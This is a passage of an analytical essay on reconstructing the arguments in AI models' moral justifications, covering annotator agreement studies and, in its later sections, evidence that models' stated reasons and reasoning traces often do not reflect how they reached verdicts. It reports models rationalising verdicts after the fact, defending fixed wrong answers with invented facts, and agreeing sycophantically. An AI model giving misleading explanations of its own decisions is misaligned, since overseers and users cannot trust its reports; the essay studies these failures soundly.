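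Pirozelli and colleagues reported only how often their two annotators gave identical ratings. They left out kappa because it becomes unreliable when nearly all the labels are the same.

### Matching premises by meaning

Counting labels doesn't work for premises that people write themselves. One reconstructor of the cheating passage might write "If a friend would want to know something, that is a reason to tell her." Another might write "We have some reason to share information that our friends would like to have." A program that compares words would find little overlap between the two, though they express nearly the same principle. It would find more overlap between the first sentence and "If a friend would want to know something, you must tell her", which is a much stronger claim.

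A better test of whether two premises match is whether somebody could reasonably accept one and deny the other. Whoever matches the premises also has to compare groups of them, because one reconstructor may state as one premise what another splits into two. The judge model in the benchmark by Kierans and colleagues did not compare groups, so it marked some correct answers as wrong.

Some of the apparent disagreement between a model and the reference argument may have come from errors by the judge that compared them, whose kappa with a human rater was only about 0.52. Kierans and colleagues chose this judge by checking its decisions against human ones on answers from just two models. They warn that it might therefore be less accurate on borderline answers written in other models' styles, though they have no direct evidence of this.

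Even with a fixed set of labels, annotators who understand a text in the same way can label it in opposite ways. Lindahl (2024), in *Disagreement in Argumentation Annotation*, describes a Swedish party's tweet saying that not discriminating between people is a matter of showing respect. One annotator marked "To not discriminate between people" as something the party was for. Two others left out "To not" and marked the rest as something the party was against. All three had understood the tweet in the same way.

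### Maps and verdicts can come apart

Two reconstructors can agree on an argument map and still disagree about whether the argument is sound. They could draw identical maps of the cheating passage that leave out the weighing premise, then disagree about whether that premise should include the words "and any other reason", without which the argument is invalid.

Different maps can also lead to the same verdict. One reconstructor might treat the friend's wish to know and the house purchase as linked premises, while another treats them as convergent. A reviewer who accepts every claim would probably approve both maps.

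Two reviewers can agree that an argument is unsound but reject different premises. One might reject the cheating argument because he thinks telling the friend is admirable but not required, and the other because he doubts that the friend's belief about her partner explains why she is buying the house. A study that recorded only "unsound" would count this as perfect agreement, so studies should also record which premise each reviewer rejected.

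### How well people agree about structure

Peldszus and Stede (2013), in *Ranking the annotators*, asked 26 undergraduates to map 23 short German texts written for the study. One text argues that energy-saving light bulbs contain toxic substances, such as mercury, and should therefore be taken off the market unless they are virtually unbreakable, which they are not. Every text had five segments, all part of the argument, so the students didn't have to filter anything out. They spent about half an hour reading the guidelines and 45 minutes drawing the maps.

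Peldszus later gave the same texts to three experts (*Towards segment-based recognition of argumentation structure in short texts*, 2014). The table shows agreement as kappa.

| What the annotators decided | 26 students | 3 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a segment takes the author's side or an opponent's | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Whether it is the main claim, a support or an attack | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Whether it works alone or together with another segment | 0.46 | not reported |
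| What it supports or attacks | 0.49 | not reported |
| The full map | 0.38 | 0.83 |

On a common scale, agreement of 0.80 or more counts as reliable and 0.67 to 0.80 as marginally reliable, so the students fell short on every decision. They agreed least about whether a segment works alone, which is roughly the choice between convergent and linked premises. That choice can change the verdict when a reviewer doubts one of the premises.

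Students also often confused undercuts with attacks on a claim. When one student marked an opponent's objection as an undercut, another student marked the same segment as an undercut only 15% of the time and as an attack on a claim 47% of the time.

The experts' agreement score of 0.83 shows that people can map short arguments consistently. But two of the three experts had written the guidelines, and the texts were written to illustrate the structures the guidelines describe. I would treat 0.83 as close to the best reconstructors could achieve, not as typical.

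People agree much less about ordinary prose. In *LLMs as annotators of argumentation* (Lindahl, 2025), two annotators with a background in linguistics marked the arguments in 30 Swedish newspaper editorials. Their alpha was only 0.15 for whether a word belonged to an argument, 0.19 for conclusions and 0.22 for premises. Each annotator marked about 60% of the words, so an alpha of 0.15 means they agreed on roughly 59% of words, compared with about 52% expected by chance.

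One annotator found 345 arguments with an average of 1.26 premises each, and the other found 195 with an average of 2.03. That comes to about 435 and 396 premises in total. They differed far more in how many arguments they divided the text into than in how many premises they found.

Annotators can also agree that a passage is argumentative but disagree about what each part does. Lindahl's 2024 paper describes Christian Stab and Iryna Gurevych's study of persuasive essays, in which annotators disagreed most about whether something was a claim or a premise, probably because one sentence can be the conclusion of one argument and a premise in the next. Lindahl also describes a study of human rights judgments in which annotators agreed about which passages were argumentative but not about the parts of the arguments.

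Such results are hard to combine into one estimate. Pirozelli and colleagues point out that argument datasets use different kinds of components and relations, and that some require each argument to form a tree while others allow more complicated graphs. A kappa of 0.5 with three labels may therefore reflect a very different level of skill from a kappa of 0.5 with twenty.

### From stated claims to implicit premises

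Reconstructors probably agree less when they have to supply unstated premises than when they only mark stated ones. Marking limits them to the sentences in the text, whereas infinitely many unstated premises could make an argument valid. None of the studies described here measured both tasks on the same texts, so we can't tell from them how large the drop in agreement is.

In Lindahl's study of online forums, some of the annotators also summarised each argument in their own words. In one thread, somebody writes that it is too much to expect a three-year-old to be happy and grateful because an adult has "made a sacrifice" and moved in with the family. Three annotators marked exactly the same words but summarised the argument differently. One wrote that the child has nothing to be grateful for, another that gratitude is too complicated and too much to ask of a three-year-old, and the third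 that the child is too small to understand what the adult has sacrificed.

The annotators would have received a perfect score for marking the text, but their summaries need different bridging premises. The first needs a principle such as "Nobody owes gratitude when there is nothing to be grateful for," while the third needs something like "Nobody owes gratitude for a sacrifice they can't understand." A reviewer who thinks the child did benefit from the move would reject the first argument but might accept the third.

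Annotators could also mark different text and still agree on an idea. Seven of eight annotators marked a sentence comparing home economics lessons to encouraging life as a housewife. Only two of them included the next sentence, which says that housewives don't belong in the year 2020. Yet one annotator who left that sentence out used the same idea in the summary. Scores based only on the marked words would have missed this agreement.

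In *Natural Language Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Gemechu, Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues tested whether models could complete arguments. They had the models choose from a list of options because, they explain, several different premises can validly fill the same gap, which makes free answers hard to score. Results from this format can't show whether two reconstructors would have written the same premise.

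Pirozelli and colleagues report 95% agreement on implicit premises, but their two annotators only rated premises that the system had already written, so the figure doesn't show that different reconstructors would find the same argument. People may accept a premise they are shown even if they would have written a different one. The average rating was also so close to the maximum that random ratings with the same average would have agreed at least three quarters of the time.

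The type of argument also matters, because it suggests which premise is missing. *Can Large Language Models Understand Argument Schemes?* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil, 2025) uses 686 arguments from online debates on questions such as whether cloning humans is ethical. Human annotators had labelled each argument with one of Walton's patterns, such as argument from consequences or argument from values, and their agreement was moderate.

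One argument in the paper is that the death penalty harms both victims' families and defendants. A reconstructor who reads it as an argument from consequences might add the premise that a policy with such bad effects should end, while one who reads it as an argument from values might add that compassion is a reason against the policy. A reviewer could accept the premise about compassion without agreeing that the policy should end, since compassion may be only one reason among several.

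### Models as reconstructors

A model can give different reconstructions of the same text. Pirozelli and colleagues noticed "considerable variability" in their system's maps between runs, though they didn't measure it. They suggest generating several maps and choosing the most coherent. That may produce a better map, but it hides the variation from a reviewer, who should know whether another run would have produced a different argument.

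Results are more encouraging for the related task of rating the quality of arguments. Lindahl cites a study in which repeated runs of the same model agreed at 0.73 to 0.98, while people agreed at 0.37 to 0.40. But the models were GPT-3 and PaLM 2, which are now very old, and scoring an argument allows much less variation than writing out its premises.

Lindahl found that small changes to the instructions in the prompt changed what the models marked, and she needed some trial and error to get usable output.

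Lindahl also compared the agreement between two models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the agreement between the people who had annotated her texts. On the editorials, alpha for whether a word belonged to an argument was 0.26 between the models and 0.15 between the people. The models also agreed slightly more than the people did on the forum threads (0.43 against 0.39), but less when marking what politicians' tweets were for or against (0.25 against 0.35). On premises in the editorials, agreement was almost the same, at 0.21 for the models and 0.22 for the people.

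Even when everyone found the same conclusion, they often gave different reasons. The two people and two models had 25 conclusions in common, but shared at least one premise for only 6 of them. One shared conclusion was that it is easy to understand why Sweden's Social Democrats talk more about how many people have jobs than about how many don't. One person's reason was that unemployment was high, so mentioning it would look bad. The other person and Claude pointed to the party's vagueness about its goal of "work for all". GPT-4o chose a remark that the prime minister had played something down at a press conference.

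These differences could change a reviewer's verdict. If unemployment turned out to be low, the first argument would fail, but the argument about the party's vagueness might still hold.

In another editorial, GPT-4o and Claude disagreed about which of two claims supported the other. GPT-4o treated the claim that each voter is sovereign on election day as a reason to think that this is the foundation of democracy, while Claude treated the second claim as a reason for the first. A measure that only checked whether both models had marked the two sentences would have shown complete agreement.

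Agreement between models may also mean less than agreement between people. Models learn from overlapping text and may have similar biases, such as favoring the same familiar moral principle. Suppose five reconstructors each misread a certain kind of passage 20% of the time. All five will misread the same passage about once in 3,000 cases if their mistakes are independent (0.2⁵ ≈ 0.0003), but once in five if a shared bias causes every mistake.

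Lindahl suggests that the models' higher agreement on two of her tasks might reflect similar reasoning. On the editorials, they may also have agreed more because both received the same short descriptions of 30 argument types, while the people worked from a whole book. The study can't separate these explanations. Both models are also more than a year old.

The reference arguments in Kierans and colleagues' benchmark all came from one model, which creates a similar risk. To reduce it, they propose generating arguments with several models or asking experts to write them from scratch. If the models tend to produce similar arguments, adding more models would help less than adding a few human writers.

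### An experiment on models' moral justifications

A direct test would start with moral justifications from several models. Each justification would have two versions, one that leaves the bridging premise unstated and one in which an editor has written it out. Philosophers and models from different developers would reconstruct the arguments independently, and none of them would see both versions of the same justification. Each model would also reconstruct each justification it was given several times, in separate conversations, so the researchers could distinguish variation between runs from variation between models.

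Other people would then match the premises by meaning, without knowing who wrote them. If reconstructors agreed much more when the bridging premise was stated, the difference would show how much of their disagreement comes from having to supply it.

The last step would be to measure how much the choice of reconstructor affects the verdict. Two reviewers would judge each reconstruction, and no reviewer would judge more than one reconstruction of the same passage. Reviewers disagree even when they have the same premises, as they did in the peer review study, so the researchers would need to subtract that disagreement. If reviewers agreed about soundness 80% of the time when they had the same reconstruction, but only 65% of the time when they had different ones, the extra 15 percentage points of disagreement would come from the reconstructors.

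The same experiment should include human justifications of similar length. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether moral arguments are hard to reconstruct in general or especially hard when a model writes them.

### Mistakes and ambiguity

The right response to disagreement depends on its cause. Some disagreement comes from mistakes. In the study by Peldszus and Stede, two students never marked a segment as an attack, apparently because they confused the side a segment was on with its function in the argument. Only 11 of the 26 students labelled every segment. The six students who were best at finding the main claim reached a kappa of 0.69 for the full map, compared with 0.38 for the whole class.

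Peldszus and Stede also looked for groups of students who agreed with one another but not with the rest, and found none. Such groups would have suggested that the guidelines allowed two stable readings. On these simple texts, most of the disagreement seems to have come from weaker or less committed annotators.

Lindahl examined disagreements about how to interpret tweets and forum posts and found that they often reflected several plausible readings rather than mistakes. She compares her results with a study of political debates by Annette Hautli-Janisz and colleagues, which sorted disagreements into those caused by errors, by vague language, and by ambiguity, where a passage has two clearly separate meanings. Errors caused most of the disagreements in that study. Lindahl looked at fewer examples and chose them to illustrate types of disagreement, so her paper can't show how common each type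 is.

Two careful reconstructors may interpret "complicit" differently in the cheating passage. If the reviewer forces them to agree, the final reconstruction will make the meaning of the passage look more certain than it is.

### Training, adjudication and keeping several versions

Training is the obvious way to reduce mistakes. The gap between the students' 0.38 and the experts' 0.83 suggests it could help a great deal, although the experts also had more experience and probably more interest in the task.

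Guidelines can make reconstructors agree without improving their reconstructions. If a rule required everyone to fill every gap with the bare conditional "if the stated premises are true, the conclusion is true", reconstructors would agree almost perfectly about the missing premise, but the reviewer would have no principle to examine. Guidelines are more useful when they settle format, such as how finely to divide claims, and leave the reconstructor to judge what the passage means.

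Another remedy is adjudication, in which somebody decides between competing versions. Lindahl describes research teams that let annotators resolve their disagreements together, asked experts to annotate part of the text as a standard, or removed the work of unreliable annotators. Many teams take the majority's label.

Discussion can preserve arguments that a majority vote would discard. When Lindahl's annotators discussed passages that only one of them had marked as argumentative, the others often came to agree with that person. They may have overlooked the argument or focused on something else in the text. Similarly, only one reconstructor may notice an unstated principle in a moral justification, so a reviewer should hear the reason for an unusual reading before rejecting it.

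When several readings survive discussion, the reviewer can keep them all. Perspectivist researchers argue that annotated data should preserve reasonable differences between annotators. Some combine everyone's views into one standard, while others keep each annotator's version separate. Separate versions work better for testing soundness, because mixing premises from two readings can create an argument that neither reconstructor found. Lindahl's thesis, *Argumentation and agreement* (2025), also goes beyond a single agreement score by examining annotators' habits and inspecting their disagreements by hand.

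The reviewer still has to exclude reconstructions that the passage doesn't support. Otherwise, anyone could make a good argument fail by adding an absurd reconstruction, such as one in which the model assumes that people should always tell others whatever they would want to know. The reviewer also shouldn't count the remaining reconstructions as votes, since five similar ones from related models may be little more informative than one.

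For the cheating passage, a useful report would say that the model's reasons support telling the friend, provided that "should" means "is the best thing to do" and that nothing the model left out outweighs those reasons. It would add that the argument for a moral *duty* to tell her also needs the disputed premise that people must always do what they have most reason to do. A reader could then see which disagreement changes the verdict, and would not have to settle what "complicit" means if the other reasons were strong enough on their own.

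## Is the reconstructed argument the one the model reasoned from?

Five philosophers could agree exactly on how to reconstruct the argument written in the cheating passage and still not know why the model told the user to speak up. The model might have reached its verdict in some other way and then written reasons to support it.

A reconstruction can describe the argument in a model's final answer or in its reasoning trace, the intermediate text that many models write first. Neither argument necessarily matches the process inside the model that produced the verdict. A reconstruction with perfect textual fidelity can therefore provide little evidence about causal faithfulness, which is how well the stated reasons match that process. Suppose the model would have said "tell her" about any affair, whether or not the friend wanted to know. The seventeen-line reconstruction would still accurately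 record what the model wrote, but line 1 would have had no effect on the verdict.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) makes the idea more precise for traces. In a faithful case, information flows from the prompt to the trace and from the trace to the answer, whereas in an unfaithful case it flows directly from the prompt to the answer and the trace is a by-product. A faithful trace therefore has to be both sufficient, meaning that it determines the answer, and necessary, meaning that the model did not get the answer directly from the prompt. Sufficiency alone is easy to achieve, because any trace that ends with "so she should tell her friend" determines the answer, whatever came before.

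Training gives developers little assurance that the reconstructed argument will match the one the model reasoned from. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out that the developers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, rewarded it for correct answers in the right format without directly considering the content of its reasoning traces.

### Moral reasons and moral choices

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* compares the reasons models gave with the actions they chose in six classic dilemmas, such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his dying wife. Judge models sorted more than 600 responses into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. The judges put 86% of the responses in the top two stages, compared with about 20% for people.

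Reasons and choices were strongly associated overall (Cramér's V = 0.61, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). But some models, especially GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, tended to give high-stage reasons for choices that the paper considers typical of stages 3 and 4, a pattern it calls "moral decoupling".

Kohlberg's stages probably don't apply to choices. He classified people's reasons, because someone can defend either choice at any stage. A man who refuses to steal the drug might be afraid of prison, or he might think everyone's property deserves respect. A mismatch between the stage assigned to a choice and the stage of the reasons given for it therefore doesn't show that the reasons fail to support the choice. A reviewer could check that support more directly by reconstructing the argument. The paper also acknowledges that its evidence is correlational and can't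 show what produced the mismatch.

Stronger evidence comes from changing how a dilemma is presented and seeing whether the verdict changes. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) did this in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They asked four models who was at fault in 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly.

| What changed | Share of verdicts that changed |
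|---|---|
| Nothing (the same question again) | 4–13%, depending on the model |
| An irrelevant detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| The point of view of the story | 24.3% |
| The explanation came before the verdict | 22.8% |
| The instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| No instructions or verdict labels | 55.0% |

The last three figures come from a smaller sample of 100 posts. The 55% is the least certain, because another model had to infer a verdict from free-form advice. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that retelling a story from another point of view can subtly change how the narrator's intentions come across, so some of the resulting changes in verdict may have been reasonable.

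In one of their examples, a man questioned his girlfriend's request for Earl Grey tea because caffeine makes her very anxious, and he asks whether he was wrong to do so. Three of the four models said nobody was at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", those three models blamed him. Claude 3.7 Sonnet explained that he was "overstepping boundaries".

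The man nudged his girlfriend to reconsider in both versions. A reconstruction of Claude's second answer would contain a premise about the nudge and a principle about respecting her choices. Both apply equally to the first version, so the argument leaves out whatever made Claude's answers differ. If the man's self-assurance was a reason to blame him, the explanation should have included it.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the models' explanations are rationalisations fitted to the verdict. The tea example supports this better than their general evidence does. They found that the explanations' vocabulary and confidence changed with the presentation, but this would also happen if the explanations had produced the verdicts. The change in confidence was also tiny. Retelling a story in the third person raised the balance of confident over tentative words by 0.082 per 100 words, or about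 one word in 1,200.

### Reasons given before and after the verdict

If a model states its reasons before its decision, those reasons can influence the decision. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the order matters by giving models 640 dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. One condition asked for the reasons first, and the other asked for the decision first. A judge model classified each reason as consequentialist (about outcomes) or deontological (about duties and rights).

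Averaged across models, about 62% of the reasons were consequentialist when models gave them after deciding, compared with 53% when they gave them before. But models favored the larger group less when they decided first, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 1 means always saving the larger group, compared with 0.79 when they reasoned first.

Reasons that models gave before deciding also correlated more strongly with their decisions. Samway and colleagues take this as a sign that those reasons are more faithful, though they say they can't establish causality. The correlations compare whole models, so they can't show that a particular reason led to a particular decision. A reviewer who wants faithful reasons should probably still ask for them before asking for the verdict. But the model may then reach a different verdict from the one it gave the user, and the new reasons won't explain the original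 verdict.

### Do traces drive the answers?

*MOREBENCH* used criteria written by experts to score the moral reasoning in 14 models' traces and final answers. Models with better traces tended to have somewhat better answers when the scores were adjusted for length (r = 0.47, p = 0.08), but the correlation was weak without the adjustment (r = 0.21, p = 0.47). Neither correlation is statistically significant by the usual standard, and even a strong one would show only that some models write both better traces and better answers.

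A second experiment is more informative. The researchers replaced three models' traces with ones that experts had written for 30 dilemmas. When the expert's trace argued against the model's original choice, the model switched in 81 to 92% of cases. When it argued for the original choice, the model switched in only 1 to 10%. (The paper's text and its results table disagree about which three models these were.)

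*MOREBENCH* concludes that traces are probably faithful in moral cases. The experiment is evidence against the idea that models ignore their traces, but it doesn't show how a model comes to write its own trace. A model could reach a verdict first, write a trace that supports it, and then follow the trace back to that verdict.

*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) reports that one model, LLaDA, both wrote justifications to fit a given verdict and relied heavily on justifications when reaching a verdict. LLaDA can fill in missing text in any order, and the task was fact-checking, not moral judgement. When researchers fixed a wrong verdict in advance and had LLaDA write the justification, it defended the verdict about half the time, using faulty logic (37%) or invented facts (13%). When they then gave it those bad justifications and asked for only the verdict, it was right 57.3% of the time,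 compared with 97.1% when it had good justifications.

Other recent work on non-moral tasks suggests that models often settle on an answer before they finish reasoning. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) used the internal activity of nine openly available models to estimate when each had settled. When this differed from when the answer appeared in the trace, the model had usually settled earlier and the trace continued with more reasoning. All nine models were fairly small, so the result may not apply to the largest ones.

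*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which models often used a hint in the prompt without mentioning it. It also cites evidence that traces tend to be faithful when a model needs the reasoning to get the answer. Traces may therefore be less faithful for moral advice. A model probably needs its trace to multiply large numbers, but it can say that a friend deserves the truth without working anything out.

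Some traces may contain no single argument to recover. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, three models reasoned about moral questions in four steps, and another model scored how far each step drew on each of five ethical theories. The leading theory changed in 55 to 58% of transitions between steps, and only 16 to 18% of traces kept the same one throughout. These figures exaggerate the instability, since the leading theory averaged fewer than 30 points out of 100 and the prompt gave each step a different task. But summarising such a trace with one principle may still make the reasoning look more consistent than it was.

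### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also look for the parts of a model that produce its verdicts. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) found such parts in all 14 models it examined. When researchers ran a model on one prompt but replaced the outputs of certain components with those from a similar prompt, the moral answer changed.

It is harder to say what those components respond to. In the paper's example, a model has to complete the prompt "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally". The prompt describes a moral situation, calls for a judgement and contains the word "morally", and a component could be responding to any of the three. Identifying the components that affect the verdict therefore falls well short of identifying a premise.

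*Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) proposes the standard that the internal features carrying the morally relevant information, which could be medical, legal or social, should cause the verdict however the question is worded. A model could meet this standard, and so respond to the right facts about the friend, without containing anything that resembles a premise, such as a general principle about friends.

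### Do explanations predict what a model will do next?

An explanation that reveals how a model decides should help people predict its other decisions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models in this way. Five other models predicted how each would answer a slightly different question, first without its explanation of the original answer and then with it. The measure was how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

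gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors were right 70% of the time without the explanation and 76% with it, the gain would be 0.06 / 0.30 = 20%. The actual gains ranged from 11 to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that gave the same answer, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack.

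The most striking failure came from the only one of the seven datasets that was about moral choices. GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It chose not to swerve, explaining that the numbers were equal and it would follow the principle of "not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, breaking the principle it had stated. Claude Opus 4.5 broke its own stated principle in much the same way. Each model answered each question only once, so chance may have played some part.

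Across all the datasets, between 5 and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the next answer wrong after reading them.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) asked two Qwen models to explain their unusual behaviour or mistakes in open-ended conversations. The explanations didn't help anyone predict what the models would do in altered versions of those conversations. Training the models to explain themselves made the explanations more useful to weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the models made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Mayne and colleagues got a more hopeful result using short profiles with two possible answers, but it may not carry over to moral advice, which is more like the open-ended conversations.

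### Testing whether a model holds premise (A)

A reviewer can test whether a model holds a premise that a reconstructor has attributed to it without looking inside the model. In the cheating example, premise (A) is that people should always tell others what they would want to know. Line 2 of the longer reconstruction is a weaker alternative, that a friend's wish to know is a reason to tell her.

The simplest test is to ask about other cases that the premise covers, each in a new conversation and without mentioning the premise.

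| The user's friend would want to know... | Answer if the model holds (A) | Answer if it holds only line 2 |
|---|---|---|
| the questions for her job interview with the user | Tell her | Probably don't, because it is unfair to other candidates |
| about her surprise party | Tell her | Probably don't, because it would spoil the party |
| that her flight is cancelled | Tell her | Tell her |

The flight case shows whether the model is simply reluctant to recommend telling people things, though it doesn't distinguish between the two premises. If the model repeatedly says no to the first two cases and yes to the third, it doesn't reason consistently from (A). A reviewer who called the original argument unsound because (A) is false would then have refuted a premise that the model also rejects.

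Three yeses would be weaker evidence for (A), because other premises, such as "Friends should have no secrets," could also explain them. A no is also ambiguous. People sometimes sincerely accept a principle until they meet a counterexample, and the test can't distinguish a model that never held (A) from one that held it but failed to apply it.

The next test is to vary the fact that the premise relies on, which is that the friend would want to know. The user never said this, so the reviewer can't simply delete it from her question, but can write one version in which the friend has said she would want to know about an affair and another in which she has said she would rather not. The second version also adds a reason for silence, respect for the friend's wishes, so a third version should leave her wishes unknown.

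Suppose the model says "tell her" in 19 of 20 runs when the friend wants to know and in 18 of 20 when she doesn't. Her wish may have made little difference, even though the model listed it first among its reasons, or the house purchase may have been enough by itself. To find out which, the reviewer should remove the house purchase, both alone and together with the wish. If the number falls to 6 of 20 only when both are gone, either reason was enough without the other, and the reconstructor was right to treat them as convergent. Complicity is harder to remove, because any silence would leave the deception in place.

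Each version needs many runs, because the models in the Reddit study changed 4 to 13% of their verdicts even when the input stayed the same. The reviewer should also make an irrelevant edit, such as changing the day the user found out, and check that it has less effect than removing the reason. The order of verdict and explanation has to stay the same in every run.

The last test is to offer the model several reconstructions and ask which one matches its argument. The list could include (A), line 2 and a decoy that the passage doesn't support, such as the principle that friends should always disapprove of affairs, and it should include "none of these". The reviewer should shuffle the order between runs, because some models' choices depend on it. If the model picks the decoy about as often as the others, its choice is very weak evidence of which argument it used. If it reliably picks (A),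 the reviewer can check that choice against its answers about the interview and the party.

### Why a model's agreement is weak evidence

The model might say yes to almost anything, so asking it, "Did you mean that people should always tell others what they would want to know?" would be quicker but possibly unreliable. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva cite research by Myra Cheng and colleagues in which, in nearly half of the forum cases, models sided with whichever of two conflicting moral perspectives they were shown.

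Suppose a model accepts 95% of correct reconstructions and 80% of incorrect ones. If a reviewer thinks a reconstruction has a 50% chance of being correct, the model's acceptance should raise that only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or about 54%. A rejection would be more informative and should lower it to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20), or 20%.

Agreement can also affect later answers. Once the model has accepted (A), that acceptance is part of the conversation, and the model may recommend sharing the interview questions to stay consistent with it. The reviewer would then be testing a premise he had supplied himself.

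The model's opinion has some value, since Mayne and colleagues found evidence that models' own explanations have some advantage over explanations from other models. But a model asked about an earlier answer can reread the same words as the reviewer, so its response may be just another interpretation of them.

### Judging the argument whatever caused it

Much of this may not matter to the user with the cheating friend, because she can check the reasons in front of her. If her friend would want to know and is about to buy a house because of a false belief, those facts are reasons to tell her, whether or not they influenced the model. People judge one another's arguments in the same way. For example, a barrister's case for acquittal can be sound even though she makes it because she is paid.

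*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) points out that a trace can reflect what a model relied on and still be incorrect. Conversely, reasons that played no part in producing a verdict can still justify it.

Judging the argument on its merits is enough when a reader weighs the reasons for herself and knows enough to notice what is missing. If the model reached its verdict before producing reasons for it, the considerations it left out are likely to be those against the verdict, such as the risk that the partner will turn violent. If she finds the reasons unconvincing but follows the advice anyway because the model is usually right, she is trusting the process that produced the verdict, so it matters whether that process responds to the facts about her friend.

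Testing whether the stated argument is sound isn't enough for a developer who wants to know what the model will do in a new case. Suppose a company plans to let a model decide by itself when to tell customers about faults in its products. A sound argument for telling one customer doesn't show that the model will tell the next one, because the stated premises may have had nothing to do with the decision. A reviewer could reasonably have judged that GPT-5.2's argument for not swerving was sound, since many people would accept that a driver shouldn't intervene to kill one group instead of another when the numbers are equal. But anyone who used that argument to predict the model's next choice would have been wrong.
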